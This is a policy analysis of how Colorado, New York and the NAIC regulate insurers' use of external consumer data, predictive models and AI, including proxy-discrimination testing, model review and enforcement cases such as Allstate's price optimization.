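The law, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources*, Colorado Revised Statutes (2021), covers race, religion, sex, disability and several other traits, and applies to everything from marketing to claims handling. One of its bans concerns external consumer data (information that supplements traditional underwriting) and any model that uses it. The law's examples of such data include credit scores, homeownership, education, occupation, shopping habits and social media use.

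### What counts as unfair discrimination in Colorado

Under the law, unfair discrimination includes using external data or a model when three things are true:

- The data or model is correlated with a protected trait.
- Using it results in a "disproportionately negative outcome" for people with that trait.
- The negative outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

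The first two elements describe little more than a demographic disparity. The third brings back the cost standard, but the law doesn't explain how to measure the excess. In the earlier renting example, group B drivers pay $36 more on average than group A drivers, and their expected claims are $100 higher. A regulator who compares the two groups would find the renter factor lawful, because the difference in price is smaller than the difference in expected claims. A regulator who compares renters with owners within each group would find that renters cost no more to insure, so nothing justifies charging them $60 extra. Regulators writing a testing rule would have to choose between these readings.

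Insurers don't have to ask customers their race. The commissioner must give insurers a reasonable time to fix a discriminatory model, and must let them use data sources and models that the state has already assessed and cleared.

The law also treats everything the regulator obtains under it as a trade secret. Nobody can get this material through a public records request or use it as evidence in a private lawsuit, though the commissioner may publish aggregated or de-identified data. A customer who sued a Colorado insurer, as Andrea Stevenson sued Allstate in California, could not get the insurer's test results from the regulator.

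### The governance rule

Colorado's Division of Insurance split the work into two rules. One, in force for life insurers since November 2023, governs how a company supervises its data and models. The other, still a draft, would test whether the models discriminate.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements* extended the first rule to car insurers and health plans on October 15, 2025. Each company's board or a board committee must oversee the use of external data. The company must keep an inventory of its data sources and models, including each version, and monitor its models for changes in performance. It remains responsible for data and models it buys from vendors. Although the law protects many traits, the rule requires insurers to look only for discrimination by race.

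Each year the insurer sends the Division a report of no more than ten pages, in which an officer attests that the company complies. If the insurer can't attest to this, it must submit a plan to correct the problem. A company that uses no external data has to attest to that instead.

The 2025 amendments also changed when an insurer has to act. The original rule required it to have a system for remedying unfair discrimination "if detected". The new wording is "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". This looks more like a narrowing of the duty than the augmentation that the law firm Debevoise describes in *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025). The Division had established no testing requirements, so an insurer that found a problem through its own testing could argue that the rule didn't require it to act.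 The law's general ban on unfair discrimination would still apply. Debevoise also notes that the Division dropped a proposed requirement for insurers to document an evaluation of their external data for bias.

### The draft test

The Division released its draft testing rule, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, in September 2023. It applies only to life insurers, which use external data to decide whom to accept and what to charge. Each year a life insurer would go through up to four steps:

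1. Estimate the race of everyone who has applied since the insurer began using external data. The draft prescribes BIFSG, the method Washington, DC, used, with four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and white.
2. Compare approval rates with those of white applicants, using a logistic regression, which models a yes-or-no outcome. The insurer may control for the type of policy, the amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
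3. Compare premiums per $1,000 of cover, using a linear regression with the same optional controls.
4. If step 2 or step 3 reveals a large enough gap, test the individual variables to find its source.

A gap in approvals leads to step 4 only if it is at least five percentage points and statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05. This means that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed less than 5% of the time.

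Suppose an insurer approves 88% of its 10,000 white applicants and gets these results for the others, after the controls:

| Estimated race | Applicants | Approval rate below white applicants' | p-value | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1,500 | 4.8 points | Below 0.001 | Nothing, because the gap is under 5 points |
| Black | 1,000 | 5.3 points | Below 0.001 | The insurer tests individual variables |
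| Asian or Pacific Islander | 60 | 6.0 points | 0.23 | Nothing, because the gap is not significant |

The largest gap is not tested further because it is based on only 60 applicants. The Hispanic and Black applicants fare almost equally badly, but only the gap for Black applicants has consequences for the insurer.

For premiums, the size threshold is 5% above the average for all policies. If that average is $2.00 per $1,000 of cover, the threshold is $2.10. On a $500,000 policy, a group that pays $1,055 a year ($2.11 per $1,000) needs further testing, while a group that pays $1,045 ($2.09 per $1,000) does not.

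Comparing what a group pays with the average for all policies, rather than the average for white customers' policies, makes the threshold easier to meet when the group is large. If half of an insurer's customers are Hispanic and pay $2.16, and the other half are white and pay $2.00, the overall average is $2.08. The Hispanic customers pay 8% more than the white customers but only 3.8% more than the average, so the insurer can stop testing.

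### How the draft tests a single variable

In step 4 the insurer runs two regressions on its approvals or premiums. Both include every external and traditional variable, and the second also includes estimated race. The insurer then compares each external variable's coefficient in the two regressions, as the FTC did with credit scores in 2007. If a coefficient differs at all, the variable, and any model that uses it, counts as unfairly discriminatory under the draft, and the insurer must immediately take reasonable steps to fix the problem.

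Say a low credit score adds $0.30 per $1,000 of cover in the first regression and $0.29 in the second. Huang and Hooker would not call it a proxy, because the effect changed by only about 3% and they require more than 10%. Under Colorado's draft, the one-cent change is enough to make it a proxy. A rise from $0.30 to $0.31 would also be enough, even though it means that race had been masking part of the variable's effect.

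The step as drafted has a second flaw, because it tests the insurer's decisions instead of its customers' claims. The insurer in the renting example charges every renter $60 more than every owner, whatever their group. A regression on premiums therefore gives renting an effect of $60 whether or not it controls for group, and the variable passes. In a regression on claims, controlling for group would reduce the effect from $60 to zero, showing that renting is a pure proxy. Real underwriting decisions are messier and a regression only approximates them, so coefficients will usually move a little for reasons unrelated to race, and the step could fail a harmless variable.

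### The actuaries' objections and the insurers' counter-draft

The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the draft's aim but raised part of this problem in a letter to the commissioner that October. The actuaries wrote that adding variables to a regression often changes the coefficients of those already in it, so an insurer could fail the test for purely mathematical reasons. A minimum size for the shift, like Huang and Hooker's 10%, would deal with much of this objection. The actuaries offered to help the Division set a threshold but didn't propose one.

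They also warned that BIFSG can give different results depending on which census the insurer uses and whether it assigns each person a single race or a set of probabilities. Debevoise also objected that the method introduces a significant error rate. These errors matter more in Colorado's draft than in Washington's audit, where they only made a published dollar figure less exact. Under Colorado's draft, an insurer whose measured gap is 4.9 points with one version of the method and 5.1 with another would have different obligations depending on which version it used.

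Another complaint was about sample size. A large insurer will find statistically significant gaps that are too small to matter, while a small insurer may find no significant gaps at all. The five-point threshold already solves the problem for large insurers but not for small ones, as the example with 60 applicants shows. The actuaries asked the Division to consider how small companies should test.

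Neither threshold comes from the law, which contains no numbers, and the draft doesn't explain why the Division chose five. That alone is probably not fatal. Washington State's commissioner lost in court because a statute specifically allowed the credit scores he had banned, whereas Colorado's statute orders the commissioner to establish how insurers can show they have tested their models. But the draft never compares a gap with losses, although the third element of unfair discrimination depends on them. An insurer could argue that the Division had declared a variable illegal without establishing everything the law requires.

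Life insurers make a related argument that some gaps reflect real differences in risk. The Academy pointed out that the approval and premium comparisons don't control for health history. If a serious illness is more common in one group, an insurer that declines applicants with that illness may exceed the threshold without using any proxy. The draft partly addresses this, because exceeding the threshold leads only to more testing, and step 4 does include health history. However, step 4 isn't reliable enough to resolve the problem.

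The American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade association, had already criticized the state's approach while the governance rule was a draft. Its senior actuary, Brian Bayerle, called the approach "extremely prescriptive" (Morelli, *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*). On June 17, 2024, the council presented its own version of the testing rule (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*).

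The counter-draft kept the screening test followed by a search for the responsible variables. Its main change, described in a letter that July from the American Academy of Actuaries (2024), was to let insurers choose how to infer race, with guidance from a list of frequently asked questions that the Division would issue. The actuaries welcomed the flexibility, asked when the list would appear, and suggested flagging only variables that contributed "materially" to the result. They also questioned whether an insurer needed to start with a regression, and whether Colorado had enough life insurance applications to produce significant results.

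If insurers can choose the method, a company could try several and keep the one that puts its gap at 4.7 points. The actuaries supported using more than one method to get a reasonable range of results, which would help prevent this if insurers had to report all the results.

The Division met on September 3 to discuss the counter-draft. Afterward, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) agreed with participants who had said that premiums are generally a poor outcome to test, because life insurance premiums depend on many factors outside the models. That concern is sensible if the aim is to find a fault in one model, but customers pay the premium, and a test that stops at the model's output would miss any bias the insurer adds later.

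### New York's questions for insurers

In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which contains no numerical thresholds and leaves each insurer to design its own test. The letter applies to all types of insurance, but only to underwriting and pricing. It covers external data and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and Alston & Bird's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Final Guidance to Insurers* (2024) points out that an AI system can be covered even if it uses only traditional data. The letter sets out how the department interprets existing laws and did not change them.

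An insurer must first consider whether its external data are correlated with membership of a protected class in a way that may lead to unlawful discrimination. If they are, it must consider whether a legitimate business necessity requires their use. The department's January 2024 proposal was stricter, according to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024), and would have required insurers to demonstrate that their data did not serve as a proxy. Under the adopted guidance, insurers must still be able to show a statistically significant and rational relationship between each external variable and the risk they cover.

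The insurer then assesses its underwriting and pricing as a whole, in an order described by Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024), in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*:

1. Does the system have a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers or on a protected class? If there is no initial evidence of one, the assessment ends.
2. Is there a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation for the effect? If not, the insurer must change the system and start again.
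3. Is there a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet the insurer's business needs? If so, the insurer should adopt it and start again. If not, it may use the system but must repeat the search at least once a year.

The insurer should do all this before it starts using a system, at regular intervals afterward, and whenever it materially changes the system. It must document its reasoning and give the documents to the department on request.

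The third question goes further than the cost standard. A credit score that accurately predicts claims would normally have a legitimate explanation, but the insurer still has to look for a substitute. Suppose it finds that replacing the score with mileage would cut the gap between two groups' average premiums from $80 to $30 and make its predictions 2% less accurate. Whether mileage "reasonably" meets its needs is a matter of judgment, and the insurer may decide that it doesn't if it fears losing its lowest-cost customers to competitors. The FTC looked only at credit data when it searched unsuccessfully for a fairer credit score, but New York's insurers have to consider other variables too.

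The letter suggests six kinds of statistics and encourages insurers to use several. In the Colorado example, where approval rates were 88% for white applicants and 82.7% for Black applicants, the first three give very different impressions.

| Statistic | What it measures | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | One group's rate of favorable outcomes divided by another's | 0.94 |
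| Denial odds ratio | One group's odds of refusal divided by another's | 1.53 |
| Marginal effect | How a change in one variable affects the chance of an unfavorable outcome | 5.3 points, if the variable is race |
| Standardized mean difference | The gap between average outcomes, usually divided by their typical spread | – |
| Z-test or t-test | Whether the gap is statistically significant | – |
| Drivers of disparity | Which variables cause the gap | – |

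An insurer could truthfully describe the same decisions by reporting that Black applicants' approval rate was 94% of white applicants', or that their odds of refusal were 53% higher. The second result sounds far worse. Requiring several statistics makes it harder to report only the most favorable one, but the letter sets no thresholds, so the insurer still decides which result is bad enough to need an explanation.

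New York protects traits besides race, including disability, marital status and having been a victim of domestic abuse. But an insurer has to run the statistical tests only for traits that it knows or can reasonably infer, and the department doesn't expect it to collect more data. An insurer can infer something about race from names and addresses, but almost nothing about disability. It may therefore never have to measure how its models affect many of the protected groups.

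### Data and models from vendors

An insurer that buys a score may know less about it than the vendor does, and sometimes cannot see the formula. The circular letter makes the insurer responsible anyway. According to Alvarez and colleagues, the insurer has to understand what it buys and may not rely solely on the vendor's assurance that a product is lawful. It also may not use the secrecy of the vendor's algorithm to justify giving a customer a vague reason for a refusal or a higher price.

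New York also expects insurers to have written standards for choosing vendors and procedures for reporting and correcting wrong data. Where "appropriate and available", contracts should let the insurer audit the vendor or receive reports from a qualified auditor, and should require the vendor to cooperate with the regulator. Such terms may not always be available, since a small insurer may have little power to demand an audit from a company whose scores the whole industry uses. Colorado allows a vendor to send documents directly to the regulator, which may suit a vendor that doesn't want its customers to see them.

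### A prescribed test or a duty to design one

Colorado's approach would let the regulator compare companies, because all of them would use the same method, categories and thresholds. Insurers would know the requirements in advance and couldn't pick a convenient statistic after seeing the results. But any mistake in the test would affect every insurer, so the Division has to settle difficult statistical questions before it can require anything.

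New York avoided those questions and finished its letter less than six months after proposing it. Insurers can fit their tests to their products and improve the tests without waiting for a new rule. But two companies with identical results may reach opposite conclusions, and the department can discover this only by reading their documents. Examiners therefore need more skill under the letter than under Colorado's draft, where much of their work would be checking a calculation.

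The two approaches also differ in what happens after an insurer finds a disparity. New York lets insurers defend it with a legitimate explanation, but they must then look for an alternative. Colorado's draft allows no explanation once a coefficient has moved, and it requires no search for alternatives if the gap stays below the threshold. A better rule could combine the two by setting a common method of measurement that includes claims, and by requiring insurers to explain large gaps and look for alternatives. In its 2023 letter, the Academy proposed a smaller compromise, letting insurers depart from the prescribed method with the commissioner's approval.

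### Where the two tests stand

Colorado had still not adopted a testing rule by mid-2026, almost five years after its law took effect. Life insurers had asked how to complete the quantitative testing section of their annual reports. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused them from that section for 2024 and 2025 but said the section would be expected in later reports. On June 10, 2026, the Division dropped that timetable. The waiver now covers life, car and health insurers until the Division adopts testing rules for their type of insurance, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

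Car and health insurers therefore didn't have to describe such testing in their first annual reports, due that July. Their officers still had to attest to compliance with the rest of the governance rule. That attestation can show that a company has a committee, an inventory and a complaints procedure, but not that its prices are free of proxy discrimination.

Colorado had not adopted a test, so it had no basis for penalizing an insurer for failing one. It could still investigate under the 2021 law, and penalties for breaking the governance rule include fines, cease-and-desist orders and loss of a license. Because the law keeps insurers' documents confidential, a company might also correct a model at the Division's request without the public knowing.

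New York's letter has no effective date. In August 2024 Alston & Bird reported that the department's staff had not said when insurers must comply or when examinations would begin. Since the letter only interprets existing law, the department would have to show that an insurer had broken one of the underlying statutes, such as the ban on unfair discrimination. The letter sets no passing score for assessments, but a missing or careless one would help the department make that case.

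## How examiners review an insurer's models

Colorado hasn't finished its test for proxy discrimination and New York lets insurers design their own, so regulators in both states, as elsewhere, still judge pricing models largely by reading what insurers tell them. Their main guide is NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a white paper that goes well beyond the questions about models in the 2015 paper on price optimization. NAIC wrote it partly because many state insurance departments lack their own actuaries or have little money to hire outside ones. The paper covers generalized linear models for car and home insurance. It is only guidance, so each state decides how much of it to use.

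### Four levels of questions

NAIC sorts its requests by how early in a review the regulator needs the answer.

| Level | When the reviewer needs it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin any review | Data sources; the variables used; results on data held back from model building; current, indicated and selected factors |
| 2 | To continue with all but the most basic models | How each characteristic relates to losses; the spread of premium changes among existing customers; any steps to soften those changes |
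| 3 | When the earlier answers leave concerns | A rational explanation for each variable; correlations between variables; a way to calculate a customer's premium |
| 4 | When serious concerns remain | Variables the insurer tested and rejected; 5 to 10 sample records with the model's output; access to the people who built the model |

The Level 1 comparison of factors is the most useful request for finding price optimization. A selected factor should move from its current value toward the indicated one, and the insurer has to explain any that doesn't. In the earlier example, the current factor was 0.90 and the data indicated 0.85. An insurer that selected 0.93 would have to explain why, and one that stayed at 0.90 would have to justify the gap from 0.85 if it was significant. The class definition in Allstate's California settlement did not cover the second case.

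Under Level 2, reviewers ask how management softened premium changes for existing customers. NAIC warns that some methods weaken the link between price and expected cost so much that some states may consider them unfairly discriminatory. Allstate's transition plan in Maryland fits that description, but a chart of premium changes would not have shown that Allstate treated similar customers differently. Maryland could see this because it had records for every policyholder, whereas NAIC suggests only five to ten sample records, even at Level 4. A premium calculator would help more, because a reviewer could enter pairs of customers who differ in one characteristic. But the reviewer needs the inputs to use the calculator, and NAIC concedes that regulators can't readily get the data behind credit scores or telematics (records of how a customer drives).

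Examiners use the list of rejected variables to look for two problems. The insurer may have dropped a good predictor of claims for a reason unrelated to cost, such as price optimization. It may also have dredged the data, which means testing so many variables that some seem to predict claims by luck. If an insurer tests 1,000 independent variables that are all useless, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one with a p-value of 0.001 or less.

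Reviewers have a better defense against data dredging in Level 1. A useless variable that got through by luck has only about a one in 20 chance of passing a 5% significance test on fresh data that the modelers held back. This protection disappears if they looked at that data while they were still choosing variables, so the NAIC tells reviewers to ask about that too.

### Models without a table of factors

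Insurers also use models that are much harder to interpret than a GLM. A random forest builds many decision trees, each from a random sample of the data, and averages their predictions. The NAIC's draft *Adaptation of the GLM Information Items* (2021) revised the white paper's requests to suit random forests. The first request, for details of data sources, applies to any model. Some others, such as the request for each coefficient's p-value, don't apply because a forest has no coefficients.

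Suppose a forest predicts that young drivers will cost 40% more than middle-aged drivers in cities but only 10% more in the countryside. The model then has no single age factor for a reviewer to compare with the filed one. A GLM can include the same pattern only if the modeler adds a term for it, which the reviewer can see. With a forest, the reviewer has to use substitutes, such as a ranking of variables by how much they improve predictions or a plot of average predicted claims at each age. If half the drivers live in cities, the plot would show young drivers costing roughly 25% more, which is too low for cities and too high for the countryside.

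### What a rational explanation can establish

At Level 3, reviewers request a "rational explanation" of why each variable should raise or lower losses. An earlier draft had required the relationship to be "logical and intuitive". The R Street Institute, a policy think tank, welcomed the change in its letter *CAS Task Force Draft White Paper, Exposed 6-12-2020* (2020) because valid variables can be counterintuitive. But NAMIC, an insurers' trade group, objected in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* that the draft imposed a causation requirement with "no basis in controlling law".

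In the final version, the NAIC wants insurers to go beyond showing a correlation but calls proof of causation "neither practical nor expected". If an insurer has no explanation, the reviewer may examine the variable more closely but does not have to reject it.

The standard can screen out strange variables. The NAIC gives the example of an insurer that uses murder or theft statistics to predict wind damage. Having to explain a variable may also discourage insurers from using one they would be embarrassed to defend.

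Asking an insurer to explain a variable is a much weaker check when the variable sounds sensible, because the insurer can nearly always write an explanation that fits a result it has already seen. Suppose a model finds that people who buy insurance late at night have more claims. The insurer could say they are tired or disorganized. If the model had found fewer claims, the insurer could say they are careful people who compare prices after work.

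A plausible explanation can also be false. In the made-up renting example, an insurer could say that renters file more claims because they park on the street. Most reviewers would accept this explanation, even though renting is a pure proxy in the example.

Reviewers could learn more from the explanation by asking what else should be true if it is right. If street parking were the cause, renters should have more claims for theft and damage to parked cars, but not for injuries in crashes. The FTC used this kind of test in 2007 when it checked whether poor maintenance explained the link between credit scores and claims. The NAIC's requests for explanations don't require such a test, and they don't require the insurer to write its explanation before fitting the model.

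The NAIC also left guidance on proxies for protected groups outside the white paper's scope. The paper tells reviewers to ask whether outside data has an "obvious correlation to protected classes", but gives no method for measuring that correlation.

### NAIC's shared reviewers

State regulators can get help from a team of model reviewers at the NAIC, which began planning the service in 2018 and developed the review process in 2019. NAIC (2025) describes the team's work in a draft manual. A state that signs an agreement can request free technical reviews, read the team's earlier reports in a shared database and add its own reports.

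Regulators can normally see only filings from their own state in the national electronic filing system. With the database, Louisiana's regulators might not have had to rely on Allstate's word about whether other states had rejected its plan.

The team doesn't recommend that a state accept or reject a model, and it doesn't analyze whether variables are correlated with unlawful characteristics. The draft manual limits the team's work to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in at least ten states, with exceptions for novel models or products. Each state could normally submit two new models a month. In June 2025, the checklist of documents that states had to supply still covered only GLMs, though NAIC planned to add other models.

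The NAIC keeps the team's reports confidential and doesn't publish a list of participating states, so outsiders can't tell how often the team finds a serious fault or whether states act on its findings. In *Actuaries at Play*, an opinion column, Hennosy dismissed the white paper's best practices as help for a reviewer who "wants to appear to understand" a model before rubber-stamping it. That accusation may be unfair, but too little about the reviews is public to refute it.

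### The 2023 bulletin and the AI questionnaire

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of artificial intelligence, which serves as a template for states to issue. Like Colorado's governance rule, it mainly concerns how a company supervises its models. It defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as a decision that harms a customer in a way that violates insurance standards. Using an accurate rating factor that stands in for race may not meet this definition, because the factor may satisfy the cost standard.

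NAIC then wrote a questionnaire to turn the bulletin's principles into specific requests. States began piloting it in March 2026, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). By August NAIC had changed its name from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the old name had caused confusion about its purpose, since the questionnaire is not a certification, a rating or a new law.

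NAIC (2026) presented version 5.0 at the end of August. This version has four exhibits, and regulators can stop after the first if an insurer uses little AI.

| Exhibit | What the insurer supplies |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each part of the business, such as marketing, pricing and claims; how many models directly affect consumers or have a material financial effect; an inventory of models |
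| B | A description of its AI program, including the board's role, testing, complaints and oversight of vendors |
| C | Details of its high-risk models, including who built them, their limitations, how and when the insurer last tested them, and any action taken against the insurer over them |
| D | Which of 24 listed types of data its models use, such as driving behavior, education, income and race, and where the data come from |

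The new version counts GLMs separately from other AI models. The Italian regulator missed GLMs because it asked only about machine learning. The NAIC also gives "retention modeling" as an example of underwriting and "price optimization" as an example of pricing. An insurer with a model like Allstate's should therefore mention it in Exhibit A, whatever the company calls it.

Insurers set their own criteria for "high-risk" models, so a company that classes its pricing model as moderate risk could leave it out of Exhibit C unless the regulator asks for it. Regulators can request the inventory and the company's risk assessment to check for this.

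### The pilot states and the industry's objections

The original plan for the pilot included ten states: Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Louisiana later joined. According to Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026), states mostly approached insurers based in their own state and coordinated which companies to include. Some states used the questionnaire in examinations they had already scheduled, while others sent it separately. States could also change the questions. The companies were not a random sample and didn't all answer the same questions, so even complete results couldn't show how common a problem is across the industry.

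Trade groups heavily criticized the plan before it began, as Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (2025). Margin notes in NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) record some of their requests. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association asked for a statement that questions about a company's governance framework did not create new requirements, and version 5.0 contains one. In response to other comments, NAIC limited some questions to "material" AI systems.

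That limit could exclude practices that harm customers. NAIC defines materiality as the dollar amount that would influence an examiner's view of an insurer's financial position. If a large insurer overcharges 5,000 customers by $200 each, the $1 million total matters to the customers but hardly affects the company's finances. Version 5.0 partly addresses this by separately counting models that directly affect consumers, but several questions in Exhibit B still cover only material systems.

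Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advised insurers to treat the pilot partly as an early examination that could influence later ones. This was reasonable, because NAIC instructs regulators to use insurers' answers when they plan further work.

NAIC's summer progress updates were mostly about the questionnaire rather than the insurers. In July, NAIC (2026) reported feedback that the wording on materiality should be tighter and the requests in Exhibit A clearer. The pilot was due to run through September, and regulators planned to consider a final version of the questionnaire at NAIC's national meeting in November. It is not clear whether they adopted it or what the completed pilot found. In November, California separately asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input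 on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

### Trade secrets and vendors' models

The NAIC acknowledged in 2020 that many items in its white paper were probably trade secrets. State law determines which of them the public can see. Insurers have resisted some requests even from regulators. The R Street Institute, a think tank, complained in *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review* that Maine had begun demanding previously undisclosed details of models that used credit-based insurance scores.

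Insurers may share more if regulators promise confidentiality, but that also stops outsiders from checking the regulators' work. Reporters could test Allstate's plan years later because they obtained customer data from Maryland, but they couldn't do the same with a confidential NAIC review or answers to the AI questionnaire.

Vendor models add another difficulty, since the insurer may not know how they work either. The white paper tells reviewers to examine a purchased score the same way as the main model. They should get a list of its variables and data sources, find out whether the state has already approved it and, if necessary, speak to the vendor's experts. The AI questionnaire adds questions about how the insurer tests a vendor's model and whether the insurer can modify it.

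These questions help only if the insurer's contract with the model's vendor lets it get the answers. At an NAIC meeting in August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, said that rights to test a vendor's model or receive notice of important updates can be hard to obtain. An update can change a model's behavior without the insurer doing anything. If many insurers use the same product, one fault can affect them all.

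NAIC's draft manual offers a partial solution by having its shared reviewers prioritize vendors that operate in many states. One review of a widely used credit score could then help dozens of regulators. NAIC has a separate working group on third-party data and models, listed in Mitchell Williams' *NAIC 2026 Spring Meeting Summary* (2026).

### Finding harmful prices or missing paperwork

Imsirovic suggested that regulators ask insurers for evidence that their controls had changed something, such as a case in which an employee overruled a model, or a limit the company imposed after a model's performance declined. He told them that a policy alone was not enough, because two insurers with the same policy can supervise their models very differently. When he asked insurers about governance, their most consistent answer was that a human was in the loop, but he had seen little written documentation.

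Even with better evidence of supervision, an examiner would learn little about prices. The insurer with the renter factor could have an active board committee, a complete inventory and a rule that it must retest every model each year. The factor predicts average claims correctly, so it would pass the accuracy tests every time. An examiner would find the paperwork in order while group B drivers kept paying more because of a proxy. Conversely, most of the British firms that failed the FCA's check of their loyalty-pricing records may not have overcharged anyone.

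A questionnaire can, however, reveal that nobody has looked for a problem, as DISB's questions about racial bias did in Washington, DC. Insurers' answers to Exhibit C could reveal similar gaps in how they check high-risk models.

Regulators can also use it to decide where to look. New Mexico's officials would have learned from a properly completed Exhibit A whether the Allstate plan they had approved contained a retention model. To find out whether loyal customers were paying more because of it, they would still have needed the current, indicated and selected premiums that Maryland requested.

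## Standards of proof and enforcement results compared

The table compares what regulators, researchers and reporters had to work with in each of the main cases, and what came of it.

| Case | Data available | Baseline for a fair price | Who had to prove what | Threshold for a violation | Result for firms and customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State bans on price optimization | Rate filings and insurers' answers | Expected cost | Insurers had to justify departures from cost | Varied with each state's definition | Insurers had to stop or refile; no known penalty |
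| Allstate in Maryland | Current, indicated and selected premiums for 92,792 customers | The indicated rate | Allstate had to justify its plan | Unequal treatment of similar customers | The plan never took effect |
| Allstate in California | Filings, internal documents, depositions | The indicated factor | Accusers had to show that Allstate considered willingness to pay | Disputed, never decided | $25 million settlement, no ruling |
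| Britain's ban on price walking | Policy records and regular data reports | The same firm's price for a new customer | Firms had to calculate the limit and keep evidence | Any renewal price above the limit | Direct Line expected to repay £30 million; motor premiums probably fell slightly |
| Credit scores (Texas, FTC) | Policies, claims and customers' race from other records | Expected claims | The agencies tested whether scores were a proxy | None set | Scores stayed legal |
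| New York's rule on education and occupation | How insurers placed customers in price tiers | Driving risk | Insurers had to justify the two factors | Use without an accepted justification | Four large insurers agreed to comply |
| Birthplace in Italy | Test quotes | The same driver born elsewhere | Researchers had to rule out random variation | None; regulators had only made recommendations | Surcharges remained in 2024 |
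| US zip codes | Quotes for one driver, average losses by zip code | Prices in other areas with similar losses | Reporters had to show a gap that risk didn't explain | 10%, chosen by the reporters | Two insurers had to adjust their California rates |
| Ethnicity and postcodes in Britain | 6.1 million policies, census figures | Insurers' expected claims | The FCA looked for markups above cost | None set | Expected costs accounted for most of the gap |
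| Washington, DC | Quotes, premiums, losses and estimated race | Equal average premiums after allowed controls | The regulator measured the gap; insurers had nothing to prove | Left blank | No announced penalty or rate change |
| Colorado's draft test | Life insurers' decisions and estimated race | White applicants' approval rate; the average premium | Insurers would have to test themselves | 5 points or 5%, then any shift in a coefficient | Not adopted |
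| New York's circular letter | Whatever the insurer chooses | None fixed | Insurers must explain disparities and look for alternatives | None fixed | No known penalty |

### Why price optimization was easier to outlaw

Regulators can use expected cost as a baseline for judging price optimization, which helps explain why bans spread even though states never agreed on a definition. Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026) counted bans in at least 18 states and the District of Columbia in February, before Texas issued its bulletin. Texas's commissioner, Amanda Crawford, stated the principle as "Insurance is about pricing risk, not pricing the customer" (Texas Department of Insurance's *TDI issues guidance to safeguard consumers from discriminatory pricing* (2026)).

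That principle doesn't settle what to do about a proxy. In the earlier renting example, charging renters $60 more is fair if the baseline is what renters cost on average, but entirely unfair if the baseline is what owners from the same group cost. If the baseline is equal average premiums, the complaint is about the $36 gap between the groups. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators debate need for proxy discrimination protections in insurance*, the NAIC's general counsel, Kay Noonan, told regulators they would have to agree on definitions before writing further guidance.

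A legislature can avoid the problem by banning a specific variable. Minnesota bans insurers from basing car insurance rates on whether a driver rents, and in 2017 the state announced that examiners had caught Farmers Insurance Exchange doing so. Farmers had to pay a $75,000 penalty and refund $315,317 to 1,620 policyholders, or about $195 each, Insurance Journal reported.

Expected cost is an imperfect baseline because the insurer produces the estimate. If an insurer overestimated its loyal customers' claims, the selected and indicated rates could match while those customers overpaid. Britain's price limit avoids this problem because it compares two prices that the firm must be willing to offer.

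### Customer records and descriptions of models

Three prices per customer were enough for Maryland to see what Allstate's plan did. California's regulator and its allies needed far more material in a parallel case against Farmers. That case began with a class action in 2015 and led to the state's first public inquiry into price optimization. The Department, the customers' lawyers and Consumer Watchdog divided up more than 70,000 documents and questioned seven employees under oath, according to the *Declaration of Harvey Rosenfield in Support of Consumer Watchdog’s Request for Compensation*.

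The legal tests explain some of this difference. Maryland objected that an insurer treated similar customers unequally, which prices can show. California's objection was that an insurer took willingness to pay into account, and prices cannot show that.

The customer records in Washington, DC, were of limited use because they left out credit scores. Even complete price records can't show whether a cap on premium changes depends on a retention model. To find out, a regulator needs either the model's predictions or a description of how the insurer used them.

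### Refusing a plan and proving a violation

Maryland rejected Allstate's plan less than a year and a half after the company filed it. The California lawsuit against Allstate took almost nine years to settle, and the one against Farmers took about five. Neither lawsuit produced a ruling on whether the company had used price optimization.

A regulator reviewing a proposed plan has several advantages. The insurer wants permission, so it has a reason to answer questions, and the regulator can refuse if the answers are inadequate. Nobody has paid the new prices yet, so there are no victims to identify and no overcharge to calculate. After the plan takes effect, the regulator or the customers have to establish who was overcharged and by how much, and the insurer has an extra defense if the state approved the rates.

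By Rosenfield's account, a California appeals court had held in 2010 that customers could not use a class action to challenge rates the commissioner had approved. Farmers went further, arguing that the commissioner could not even investigate a rate the Department had already reviewed. The Los Angeles Times (2017) described the dispute as being about whether a commissioner could order a retroactive cut or otherwise "tinker with already approved rates". The administrative law judge and a state court both rejected Farmers' argument against the investigation, but only after the company had gone to court twice.

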